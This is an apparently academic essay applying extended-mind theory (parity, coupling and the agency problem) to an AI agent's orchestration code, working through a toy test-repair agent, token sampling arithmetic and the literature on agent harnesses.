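# Does orchestration code belong to an AI agent's mind? The parity and coupling criteria of extended-mind theory

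## The code that runs an AI agent, and the extended mind thesis

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a trained neural network to carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing software or planning a trip. The network only takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for each token that could come next. Ordinary code uses the scores to pick one token, adds it to the sequence, and calls the network again. This code also carries out any action specified in the resulting text and eventually stops the process.

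The extended mind thesis comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a person's thinking can include things outside the head, such as a notebook or a button that rotates a shape on a screen, provided those things play the right role. They were writing about people, but because their account depends on the role a component plays, it doesn't rule out software. An AI agent consists of a network and the code around it, so we can ask whether that code is part of the agent's thinking or only runs the part that thinks.

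### An agent that repairs a failing test

Suppose a shop's software has a function that works out the price of an order, and one of its automated tests fails. With a discount of 10 on an order of 100 the function should return 90, and it returns 110. A programmer hands the problem to an agent. To keep things small, let every reply from the agent begin with one of three words: "edit" (change a file), "run" (execute a command, such as the test itself) or "finish". This is the whole agent:

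```
 1  context = task + text of the failing test
 2  repeat up to 20 times:
 3      reply = empty
 4      repeat:
 5          scores = network(context + reply)
 6          token  = pick(scores, temperature, top_p)
 7          add token to reply
 8          if token is the end token: leave the inner loop
 9          if reply has 2,000 tokens: leave the inner loop
10      add reply to context
11      if reply begins with "finish": stop the run
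12      result = carry_out(reply)
13      add result to context
14      if money spent is over the limit: stop the run
```

A successful attempt might take five turns. On turn 1, the reply is "run" plus the command for the test, and line 13 adds the failure message to the context. On turn 2, another "run" prints the file that contains the function. Turn 3 is an "edit" that replaces a plus sign with a minus. Turn 4 runs the test again, and it passes. Turn 5 is "finish".

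| Part | Lines | Work in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 5 | Scores every possible next token |
| Sampling code | 6 | Turns the scores into one token |
| Stop conditions | 8, 9, 11, 14 and the limit in 2 | End a reply, or end the run |
| Loop controller | 1–4, 7, 10, 12, 13 | Builds the context, calls the network, carries out requests, goes round again |

Sampling code, stop conditions and loop controller together make up the orchestration code.

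The code has two loops. If the five replies average 40 tokens, line 5, in the inner loop, executes about 200 times in this short run, although a programmer would normally count five model calls. The network's weights stay the same throughout, so any information from turn 3 that affects turn 4, such as the fact that the file has changed, reaches the network through the context that lines 10 and 13 have built up.

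The sketch is not much simpler than some working agents. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all built for programming. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, containing a loop, one tool (a command shell), a list of messages that only grows, and a couple of limits. Its published results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the developers reported the figures themselves and used different models at different dates. A single line of its code, a query to the model, covers lines 3 to 9 above, so the inner loop is part of what the programmer calls "the model".

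### One sampling step

Line 6 deserves a slower look, because it is the least familiar part of the machinery and the part that people most often count as the network's own doing. Take the start of turn 3. The agent has seen the failure message and the faulty file, and the network returns a score of 2 for "edit", 1 for "run" and 0 for "finish". (A real network scores many thousands of tokens at once, and a word may take up more than one of them. Three will do.)

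Scores are not probabilities, so the sampling code first converts them. It divides each score by a number called the temperature, raises *e* to the result, and scales the answers so that they add up to 1. For a token with score $s_i$ at temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so "edit" gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the exponential, which widens the gaps between the scores and raises the probability of "edit".

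With a second setting, top-p, the sampling code ranks the tokens, keeps them from the top until their probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a cut-off of 0.9, "edit" alone falls short at either temperature, but "edit" and "run" together exceed the cut-off, so the code discards "finish".

| Token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 |
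|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| edit | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| run | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| finish | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | removed | removed |

The code then lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number in that range to select the action. At temperature 1, a number below 0.67 selects "edit", one from 0.67 to 0.91 selects "run", and anything higher selects "finish". A draw of 0.80 therefore selects "run", but at temperature 0.5 the same draw selects "edit". At temperature 1, a draw of 0.95 stops the agent with the bug still in place, unless the top-p cut-off is on, in which case the agent runs the test again.

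The network returned 2, 1 and 0 in all of these cases. The agent's next action differed because of two settings and a random number, none of which came from the network. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1 and the randomness disappears. Programmers usually treat a setting of zero as an instruction to take that token every time. Raising the temperature lowers the top-scoring token's probability and can even undo the trimming. At temperature 2, "edit" and "run" have a combined probability of only about 0.81, so "finish" survives a cut-off of 0.9.

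### How a run ends

The network initiates only some of the endings. It can end a reply with the end token, a special token it learned in training to score highly when a text is complete (line 8). It can end the whole run with the word "finish" (line 11). A reply or run also ends when it reaches a limit on tokens, turns or money (lines 9, 2 and 14), regardless of what the network has scored highly.

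When the text is ready to end, the network only gives the end token a high score. Line 6 has to draw that token, and line 8 has to detect it, before generation stops. Saying that the network "chooses" to stop is convenient shorthand that leaves out these two steps. Without line 8, the program would treat the end token like any other and keep generating text until line 9 stopped it.

Most agent software stops when the model signals that it is done, with a fixed limit as a backup. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys the documentation of seventeen agent frameworks, chosen deliberately rather than at random, and the last five added all wait for a signal from the model. LangChain's loop runs until a reply contains no tool request. AutoGPT's older loop gives the model a finish tool to call. Vercel's toolkit stops when a reply contains no tool request or, by default, after 20 steps, the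 same number as in line 2. In the harness that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, one phase of each cycle sends the model's output either to a tool or to final delivery, so the output determines whether the work is over. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists more exit conditions for its own system, including a finish signal, a limit of about 100 steps, a spending cap, a final failure, a safety stop and a cap on output.

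If line 9 imposes a stop while the network is partway through an edit, the agent is left with half an instruction, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* warns that a careless harness will execute it. To prevent this, Pi, one of the agents in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, refuses every tool request in a reply that hit the length limit, since a truncated request can look valid. Pi otherwise has no turn cap or spending limit, and its makers document these absences as deliberate.

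Other stops depend on the network's output, but the network does not choose them. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, aborts a run after five identical tool requests in a row, and after thirty turns on a single prompt it starts asking a language model whether the agent is stuck. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, can instead prevent a run from ending. If the network produces a final answer after changing code files and there is no fresh evidence that the changes work, Hermes's code rejects the ending and runs the network again. In the test-repair example, such a loop controller would reject a "finish" on turn 4, straight after the edit.

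### What engineers mean by a harness

Engineers call the software around the network a harness. They agree more on the formula that an agent is a model plus a harness than on what a harness includes. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, state that the term has no settled definition. Barbaste and colleagues take it to cover everything except the model. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, defines it more strictly, with four conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient: a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation; tools with which the model can alter an outside environment; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that works whether or not the model complies.

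The fourteen lines above meet the first two of those conditions but not the third. They have a loop and tools, and the cap of 20 turns is a control that needs no cooperation from the model. But Macedo requires that the content of the task decide what goes into the context, and lines 10 and 13 append everything. By this definition, the test-repair agent has only what Macedo calls a naive wrapper, not a harness. Mini-SWE-agent seems to fail in the same way, although Barbaste and colleagues treat it as proof of how small a harness can get. Macedo is not quite consistent on this point, because the same paper accepts as an "embryonic harness" a minimal loop that re-runs the tests at each step and declares success only when they pass, which doesn't involve selecting context.

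The disagreements that matter most for the philosophical question concern where sampling and stopping belong. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) counts temperature, sampling strategy and token limits as parts of the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, but gives the harness the decision about when execution may stop. If the output is finished text, the model includes the step that picks tokens, so line 6 of the code falls inside the model on this definition and outside it on the first.

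Stop conditions tend to fall into two groups. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide the harness into six components and put stopping criteria in the control loop, but budget control in a separate layer for verification and governance. Gertler and colleagues divide it into eight, and put stopping because the task is done under orchestration and planning, but stopping because time or loops have run out under runtime management. Neither group was thinking about minds, but both made a distinction close to the one between stops that start with the network and stops imposed on it.

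Definitions of the harness also differ on where it ends. Gertler and colleagues exclude the environment the agent works on, such as the shop's code, while Seong and colleagues include the filesystem and browsers that come with the agent. Here, "harness" has the broad sense of the whole software layer around the network, including prompts, tools and context management. "Orchestration code" excludes the prompts and the tools themselves but includes the sampling code, however engineers classify it.

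### Tetris, and Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers begin with a video game. In Tetris, shapes fall from the top of the screen and the player has to fit them into gaps below. A player can work out whether a shape fits by rotating it in the imagination, or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, two cognitive scientists whose measurements Clark and Chalmers use, put a 90-degree turn at about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination. On the screen the turn takes about 100 milliseconds, plus roughly 200 to select the button. Players exploit the difference. They often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, and not only to move it into place. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world in order to help thinking along, as against a pragmatic action, which changes the world because somebody wants it changed. (The test-repair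 agent does both. "Run" serves to find something out, and "edit" serves to alter the file.)

The argument's next case is a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would call what the implant does part of the player's thinking. By stipulation, the button on the screen performs the same computation, so the only difference is that one is inside the skull and the other is outside. Treating that difference as decisive would assume what the argument was supposed to settle. So the rotation on the screen counts as part of the thinking too. This step relies on the parity principle, which says that a process should not be excluded from thinking merely because it happens outside the head.

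Clark and Chalmers use a second case to argue that beliefs, and not only bits of processing, can extend outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person holds without currently thinking of it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and that this belief was partly in the notebook.

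Clark and Chalmers's reason for counting Otto's notebook entry as a belief is largely explanatory. Inga's desire and belief explain her walk. Explaining Otto's walk by saying he believed only that the address was in his notebook would bring the notebook into every explanation of what he does, without adding anything. They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook mistakenly says 51st Street, so he walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs and that the difference lies entirely in their notebooks.

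A notebook counts as part of someone's mind only if it meets certain conditions. Otto's meets the condition of reliable availability because he uses it constantly and has it when he needs it, and the condition of automatic endorsement because he trusts what he reads in it without checking. The discussion of Tetris and similar cases adds a third condition, two-way coupling, in which the person and the outside thing act on each other and jointly shape behaviour. A rough test for this, the removal test, is whether competence drops when the thing is taken away.

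Sampling code and loop controllers process information more than they store it, so they resemble the Tetris case more than Otto's notebook. The notebook is a closer match for fixed settings, such as a temperature of 0.5 or a cap of 20 turns, which sit in a file and shape what the agent does whether or not anything currently refers to them. Both cases differ from the loop controller in who starts the interaction. Otto opens his notebook and the player presses the button, but the loop controller calls the network. The network never calls the controller, except in the weak sense that some of its output determines what the controller does next.

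### Extended or merely embedded

Everyone agrees that the orchestration code matters, since no test gets repaired without lines 2 to 14. That is compatible with two different positions, which the literature on agents often conflates.

On the extended view, the outside component is part of the thinking, as the notebook is part of Otto's memory. On the embedded view, the thinking happens inside the thinker but depends on the surroundings. On an embedded reading of Tetris, pressing the button gives the player a better picture to think about, but all the thinking happens in the player's head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction between embedded cognition, which takes place within an environment that constrains it, and extended cognition, which includes tools as active parts.

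Performance figures cannot decide between the extended and embedded views, because defenders of both would expect a better harness to improve results. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison on fifty mobile-software tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2 per cent with one harness and 12 per cent with another. The two set-ups may not have used equal amounts of computing. Even if the whole gap came from the harness, a defender of the extended view would say that the better harness added to the agent's thinking, while a defender of the embedded view would say that it gave the same thinking better conditions.

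Texts on agent engineering occasionally take a position on this question, usually in passing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the language model and leaves execution, memory and communication to a harness that "does not second-guess model outputs". This is too simple as a description of how people build agents, since Hermes's veto does second-guess the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) leans the other way and holds that the harness shapes an agent's "effective cognition" and sets its "practical cognitive boundary", which sounds like the extended view. But the same passage also describes the agent's competence as arising from being embedded in a well-organised environment, and then cites the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, for whom cognition is spread across people and artefacts and does not belong to an individual mind. These are three different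 claims, and the paper does not settle on one.

Clark and Chalmers prefer the extended reading because it makes explanations simpler. When a Scrabble player shuffles the tiles on her rack to find a word, one can describe this as a long series of inputs to her brain and actions by her hands. They find that description needlessly complex, and say that nobody would talk that way if the shuffling happened in her head. This argument doesn't obviously carry over to software. A programmer who wants to know why the agent quit with the test still failing needs the long description: the network gave "finish" a score of 0, the temperature was 1, no cut-off was on, and the draw came out at 0.95. Describing all of this simply as the agent's thinking would leave out the details that explain why it quit.

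The question is whether any of the orchestration code is part of the agent's cognition, or whether all of it only runs, feeds and halts the part that is. It asks where an agent's cognition would lie if it has any, so someone who doubts that a neural network thinks can still ask it. The question is also separate from whether the agent is conscious. Clark and Chalmers point out that much of what goes on in a human brain is cognitive without being conscious, including memory retrieval and language processing, and they leave open that experience may depend on the brain alone. Someone could therefore count line 6 as part of an agent's thinking without claiming that picking a token feels like anything.

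## Whose mind would the code extend?

Otto had a mind before he started using the notebook, including habits, memories and a wish to see an exhibition. Clark and Chalmers claim that this mind extends into the notebook. Any such claim needs a subject of extension, the thing whose mind is said to extend. Nobody disputes that Otto is the subject in his case, but there is no agreement on what the subject would be for an AI agent.

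*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that debates about machine minds usually begin too late, after people have started talking about what "the AI" thinks or feels without asking what the term refers to. It may cover a model, a context window, a retrieval system, a scheduler and a tool interface all at once. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six framings of an AI self: the weights, the instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the scaffolded or situated system. Only the last clearly includes the orchestration code. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, describes the same uncertainty about what is copied when someone copies an agent. They may copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the whole conversation so far, but none of these options explicitly includes the loop that runs the agent.

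### Three candidates

For the question about orchestration code, three candidates matter most. The line numbers are those of the test-repair agent.

| Subject of extension | Inside from the start | Needs an extension argument |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Line 5 | All of the orchestration code |
| The network with its sampling code | Lines 5 and 6 | Stop conditions and loop controller |
| The whole running system | Lines 1–14 | None of the code |

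Treating the network as the mind to be extended raises the question most sharply, because everything else in the program is then outside that mind. But the network is an odd counterpart to Otto. It does nothing between one execution of line 5 and the next. It returns a list of scores, not a word or an action, and when the scores were 2, 1 and 0, the choice of "edit" over "run" had still to be made. Otto already wanted to go to the museum when he opened his notebook, but it is hard to find any such desire in the network before line 5 called it.

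Adding the sampling code gives a system that produces words, which is roughly what programmers mean by "the model". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds it obvious that people talk to a combination of the weights, the conversational context and the inference algorithm (the procedure for running the trained network). This candidate's boundary is unclear because lines 5 and 6 yield only a single token. Producing a sentence also requires line 7 to add the token to the reply, the inner loop to repeat, and line 8 or 9 to end the loop. So this candidate either produces only one token or already includes a loop and two stop conditions.

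The whole running system is the closest match for Otto as a person. It reads files, changes one and stops when the test passes. If this system is the subject, the code is already part of it and needs no extension argument, just as Otto's hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, needs none. But being an original part doesn't make the code cognitive, since Otto's liver is an original part of him too and he doesn't think with it. Taking the whole system as the subject therefore replaces the question of whether the agent's mind extends into the code with the question of which of the agent's parts do its thinking.

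*Externalization in LLM Agents* comes close to this candidate when it states that a harness "does not merely support an already-formed intelligence". If this is right, the comparison with Otto fails, because his notebook supports a mind that he already has.

Seong and colleagues use the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which they take from a 2026 article by Vivek Trivedy for the software company LangChain, and add that a raw model is not an agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* has nearly the same equation. This definition is a good reason to use "agent" for the whole running system, but it doesn't establish where in the system the cognition is, just as defining a motorist as a person plus a car doesn't imply that the car does any of the thinking.

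Seong and colleagues' comments on the formula are in tension. They say the harness makes the model's intelligence useful, which puts the intelligence in the model. They also say the harness, not the model, determines what the agent can perceive and how it acts. Both claims could be true, just as Otto's eyes determine what he can see even though, on most views, he doesn't think with them.

### Chalmers on threads

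In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers asks what the subject is in the case of chatbots. He speaks of quasi-beliefs so that he doesn't first have to decide whether machines have beliefs. As Congdon quotes him, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing that belief, whether or not it has any mental states. By this standard the test-repair agent quasi-believes that the plus sign is the bug, since it replaces the plus sign. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, has them about the shape of the flat. So they can't show which parts of a system think, but they let him ask what the quasi-believer is.

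Chalmers considers four answers. The first is the model, but its weights are only numbers until some hardware runs them. The second is a particular piece of hardware, but a single conversation can move between machines. The third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* reports that he compares this to an Amazon shopping cart, which many machines around the world implement. But a service can switch models mid-conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing. He therefore prefers a fourth answer, the thread, which is a series of instances that each receive the conversational history of the one before. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the same candidates but favors the virtual instance, accepting that one conversation may then involve several minds, one for each model.

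An agent's run fits Chalmers's account easily. Turn 4 succeeds turn 3 because the loop controller sends the history of turn 3 back to the network. Without the controller there would be no thread, and so no lasting subject. That doesn't make the controller part of the subject, because a thread is a series of instances and the controller isn't one of them. It makes each instance the successor of the last, much as a postal service keeps a correspondence going without being one of the correspondents. The thread view leaves open whether this essential role is cognitive.

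Congdon thinks that threads, if they exist, exist only at the level of single tokens. He points out that two different models could in principle alternate token by token, and he expects the text would stay coherent, though he has not tried it. The same example can also support the opposite conclusion. If two networks took turns and the agent still repaired the test, the context and the code would have stayed constant, which seems to be a reason to treat the whole running system as the subject.

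*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) proposes another candidate, a character that emerges as a user and a language model each try to predict the other. This account is harder to apply to an agent that works for five turns with no user present.

### Digital Andy

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model can be a subject of extension, and built a system to examine the question. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt before the network runs.

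The store holds 58 of Clark's works: 7 books, 34 journal articles and 17 contributions to edited volumes, totaling about 980,000 words. The researchers cut the text into 7,931 chunks by paragraph and, separately, into 1,086 chunks by section. A second model turned each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. When a user types a question, an app converts it into numbers the same way and fetches the nearest 20 paragraphs or 5 sections. It puts these into a prompt with the question and an instruction to use them, then sends the prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The researchers also use a system prompt to instruct the model to impersonate Clark. They call the result Digital Andy.

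They asked the same model 20 questions under four conditions, kept the first answer each time and judged it themselves. The table shows the outcome for one of those questions and for a further question about Clark's cat, Lolo.

| Condition | Retrieved text | System prompt | "Who is Otto?" | Clark's cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 20 paragraphs | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Correct |
| Sections | 5 sections | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Missed |
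| Default | None | Helpful assistant | A remark on the Germanic name | Missed |
| Modified | None | Impersonate Clark | Correct | Missed |

In the modified condition, the model had no access to the store, but to the researchers' surprise it still identified Otto when instructed to impersonate Clark. It also explained "wideware", a term of Clark's that it had said it didn't know in the default condition. Evidently it had learned a good deal about Clark's philosophy in training.

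This leads to what Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. Otto needs the notebook because the address isn't in his head, or at least he can't retrieve it. If the network already contains much of what is in the store, the store looks less like Otto's notebook.

Their answer is to give Inga a notebook too. Her memory works, but suppose she looks up the museum anyway and follows the entry. The entry guides her exactly as Otto's guides him, and it seems irrelevant that she could have remembered. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper, even if she could have managed without it. It would matter if Inga read the entry and then ignored it. So the redundancy problem depends on whether the retrieved text shapes the network's answers.

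Smart and colleagues think retrieval does affect the model's answers. The model occasionally mentioned the retrieved information despite instructions not to. Without retrieval, it also failed to connect the "Dark Room Problem" with predictive processing, a theory of the brain that Clark defends. Its answers about a cat named Lolo are probably better evidence, because they were right only when the prompt included the relevant paragraph. Smart and colleagues also point out that using a store of unpublished work would have avoided the problem that the model may have already learned the material in training.

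Most orchestration code also avoids this problem. The network has no way of its own to turn scores into a token, so line 6 duplicates nothing. The cap of 20 turns does duplicate something, because the agent normally ends its run with "finish". By the reasoning about Inga, the cap has little claim to be part of the thinking in a five-turn run, where it never takes effect.

### Who calls whom

The redundancy problem didn't decide Smart and colleagues' verdict. What they call the agency problem did. In steps, it runs like this:

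1. In the standard cases of extension, the subject starts the outside process, and the process then affects the subject. Otto opens the notebook because he wants to visit the museum, and what he reads sends him to 53rd Street.
2. In the Digital Andy system, the app starts the retrieval. The network plays no part in beginning the search or in putting the results into the prompt.
3. The results reach the network only through the app. Every routine begins and ends there: the app accepts the question, searches the store, calls the network and displays the answer.
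4. Nothing in this flow of information makes the network the centre. The network could as well be part of the app's extended routines as the app part of the network's.
5. So it is at best unclear that the network is a subject of extension, and the system is not a good example of an extended one.

They also imagine a man called George who looks things up for Otto. They think the claim of extension might still hold if George acts at Otto's request, or watches him and anticipates what he needs. They see no reason to think the app is related to the network as George is to Otto.

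Smart and his co-authors reach a negative verdict on Digital Andy, with a reservation. They note in a footnote that they do not all agree on how much the agency problem matters, and that the view in the text is that of Smart, the lead author.

Part of the trouble comes from a shift in subject. When Smart and colleagues describe their system, "Digital Andy" means the network together with the retrieved text, but when they set out the agency problem, it means the network alone. The problem could not have arisen if they had taken the whole system, including the app, as the subject, because the whole system does start its own searches. Step 4 is also less even-handed than it looks. They suggest that readers who are uneasy about calling any of this cognition speak of extended computation instead, and that term suits the app, which certainly computes. But it's much harder to believe that the app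 has a mind for the network to extend.

Newer systems, in their view, avoid the agency problem because the model itself determines when to use an outside resource, as Otto does with his notebook. In active retrieval, the model first assesses whether it can answer well from its own memory and triggers a search only if it can't. Agentic models go further and use a search engine or a mathematics program without explicit instructions.

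On turn 1, the test-repair agent's reply is "run" plus a command, so the network's output helped bring about the test. But the orchestration code called the network, drew the word, executed the command and called the network again with the result. The run also begins and ends in that code. Step 3 is therefore as true of this agent as it was of Digital Andy, and it is also true of active retrieval. The model's "judgement" there depends on the probabilities of the tokens in a first attempt at an answer. Because a network only returns scores, some code has to read those probabilities and start the search.

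"Triggering" therefore covers both determining which outside process happens and making it happen. In an agent, the network's scores and the draw determine the process, and the loop controller makes it happen. If determining the process is enough, the agent escapes the agency problem for its tools, such as the command that runs the test, but not for its orchestration code. No score that the network returns selects the sampling code, the temperature or the loop. These operate whatever the scores are, and the network's output reaches the tools only through them. The output does influence whether the loop continues, but only until the limit in line 2 or line 14 applies. If triggering requires making the process happen, no agent built like this one escapes the problem, even for its tools.

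The direction of the calls probably shouldn't matter so much, because rearranging function calls shouldn't move the boundary of a mind. A programmer could rewrite the agent so that the network ran in a permanent process that fetched its next context from a queue. The network's process would then make the calls, but the scores, tokens and edits would be the same.

Otto's own parts would also fail the test. His visual cortex waits for signals from his eyes, but nobody excludes it from his mind for that reason. Otto starts things because he is a whole person. In an AI agent, the whole running system starts the searches and tests.

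### Perception and action

In an earlier essay, *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers revised the extended mind thesis in a way that bears on code like line 6. He says the 1998 article never quite stated an official thesis, and that it came closest when it claimed that outside things can be part of a subject's mind when they play the right role.

The philosopher Katalin Farkas objected that the old wording is too weak to be interesting. In an example of Clark's, Diva loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage, and an external silicon circuit, linked to the rest of her brain by wires or radio, restores it. The philosophers Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, the best-known opponents of the extended mind, readily accept that such a circuit is part of her thinking, so under that wording they would count as supporters of the view they oppose.

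Chalmers explicitly ties extension to perception and action rather than limiting the thesis to existing technology, which would make its truth depend on the date. (His colleague Ned Block likes to say that it was false in 1995 and that smartphones have since made it true.) On Chalmers's version, outside things can be part of a subject's mind "in virtue of the subject's interacting with these entities via perception and action". Otto reads his notebook and writes in it. The Tetris player sees the shape and presses the button. Diva neither perceives her circuit nor acts on it; the link is subpersonal, meaning it works below the level of anything she herself does. Chalmers also gives a version with "sensorimotor interaction" in place of perception and action, because the 1998 article suggested that Otto's use of the notebook isn't really perception.

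The network neither perceives the sampling code nor acts on it. Line 6 gets the scores directly, as Diva's circuit gets signals from her neurons. Only the chosen token enters the context, not the temperature or the random number. If we stretched the words to call returning scores an action and receiving tokens a perception, the neurons next to Diva's circuit would also perceive and act, and we would lose the distinction that Chalmers wanted.

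Much the same is true of the loop controller. When line 13 adds a message that the test has passed, the message is about the shop's software, not the controller. A controller that wrote its own notices into the context, such as the number of turns left, would be a little more like Otto's notebook.

So if the network is the subject, the orchestration code is not an extended mind in Chalmers's revised sense. The code could still be part of the agent's cognition, because Diva's circuit isn't an extended mind in this sense either, and both sides accept it as part of her thinking. Her case isn't a perfect match, since the circuit restores something her brain used to do, whereas no part of the network ever picked tokens.

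Chalmers also describes the objection to the extended mind that he considers by far the strongest. On this objection, perception and action are the boundaries of the mind, so only what happens between them can be part of it. Otto's notebook is then outside the mind, while Diva's circuit is inside. His best reply is to reject the boundary, even if this conflicts somewhat with our ordinary ideas, because a belief in a notebook can explain behaviour in much the same way as a belief in the head.

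The objection excludes the notebook, but whether it excludes the sampling code in line 6 depends on what counts as the subject. If the subject is the whole running system, the nearest thing to perception is line 13, where results enter the context, and the nearest thing to action is line 12, which carries out the reply. Line 6 lies between them, so the objection doesn't exclude it. That isn't enough to make the code cognitive, since the blood supply to Otto's brain also does its work between perception and action. If the subject is the network alone, its input is the context and its output is the scores, so line 6 falls just outside.

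## The parity principle applied to sampling, stopping and looping

So far, whether line 6 belongs to an agent's mind has depended on where the boundary of the subject lies. Clark and Chalmers wrote the parity principle to avoid disputes like this by considering only what a process does, regardless of where it happens.

Clark and Chalmers claim that an outside process is already part of the thinking if, "were it done in the head, we would have no hesitation in recognizing" it as cognitive. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this parity principle a rule of thumb. His wording there includes the phrase "for that time", so a thing can count as part of the thinking while somebody is using it and stop counting afterwards.

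The parity principle doesn't require outside things to work the way the brain does. The philosopher Gerard O'Brien objected that a notebook fails the test because it stores sentences, like a database, whereas the brain probably stores information across many simple connected units. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, in *Breaking the Waves*, replies that O'Brien should instead compare the notebook with an imaginary memory that works exactly as the notebook does but sits inside the head. Wheeler quotes Clark's later remark that the principle was meant as "a kind of veil of metabolic ignorance". Behind the veil, we ask what we would think of the notebook's way of storing things if we had found it in biology.

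Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, explains that we apply the parity test by imagining the same function inside the head, not the same physical parts. In Otto's case, we imagine tissue in his head that does what the notebook does for him, and ask whether we would count that tissue as part of his thinking. If so, we should count the notebook too, because only the function's location has changed.

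But as Akagi (2009) points out, a stone inside someone's head would not be cognitive, so being in the head isn't enough. The parity test therefore only works for someone who already has some idea of what makes a process cognitive. Wheeler compares parity to equality before the law, where two citizens have a right to equal treatment but neither sets the standard. Clark thinks common sense can set it, since we have a rough grasp of what belongs to thinking and not to digestion. Wheeler doubts this because common sense already assumes that minds are in heads. If Darwin were alive and someone stole the notebook with his sketch of the tree of life, people wouldn't wonder where part of his mind had gone. Wheeler instead wants a scientific standard, a mark of the cognitive.

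### Moving the code into the network

To use the test on an AI agent, we need an inside. With the whole running system as the subject, there is nothing to move, so the network has to play the part of the head. The test then becomes:

> Suppose the network had learned to carry out the same function in its own layers and the agent behaved exactly as before. If the network thinks at all, would we count this function as part of its thinking?

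If the answer is yes, the code that now carries out the function counts too. The 1998 wording covers only this case. Wheeler extends it to the opposite case, holding that an outside element that isn't cognitive doesn't become cognitive by moving inside. If we are unsure of the answer, the principle doesn't settle the question.

The function doesn't have to be learned, though the word "learned" makes it easier to imagine inside the network. Clark and Chalmers describe future modules that people plug into their brains for extra short-term memory or help with geometry. They hold that a module's processes are cognitive as soon as it is plugged in, just as if they had always been there. So we can't exclude line 6 just because a programmer wrote it, whereas training produced the weights used in line 5.

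Some functions would need an unusual network. Line 5 returns the same scores for the same context, so a network that chose at random would need random numbers as an extra input. A network that ran its own loop would need its last layer to feed back into its first. The test only requires us to imagine these networks, but the imagined version has to keep the function as it is, including its faults. Otherwise we would judge a better process than the one in the code.

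### Picking a token

Line 6 takes the scores of several possible tokens and returns one token. In its simplest form, greedy choice, it always returns the token with the highest score. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, it returns "edit". A final layer inside the network could do the same thing by outputting 1 for the top-scoring token and 0 for the others.

People do something similar when they look for a word. Several come to mind and they say the one that fits best. Most of us would count choosing it as part of finding the word, so greedy choice seems to pass the parity test.

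A critic could reply that the decision has been made by the end of line 5, because the scores already determine that the token will be "edit", and line 6 only reads off the result. This reasoning would exclude too much, because in any process without chance each stage determines the next, so only the first stage of a chain of thought could be cognitive.

Random choice is harder to classify. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.80 selects "run" although "edit" has the higher score, and that draw could be part of the thinking or only noise in it. Chance could affect Inga's behaviour in either way. If she can't decide between two restaurants, a random flicker in her neurons might tip her towards one. If she remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, a flicker might still make her say "51st". She has chosen a restaurant, but she hasn't chosen to say "51st". Although the flicker itself is noise in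 both cases, in the restaurant case it feeds into a process for settling on an option.

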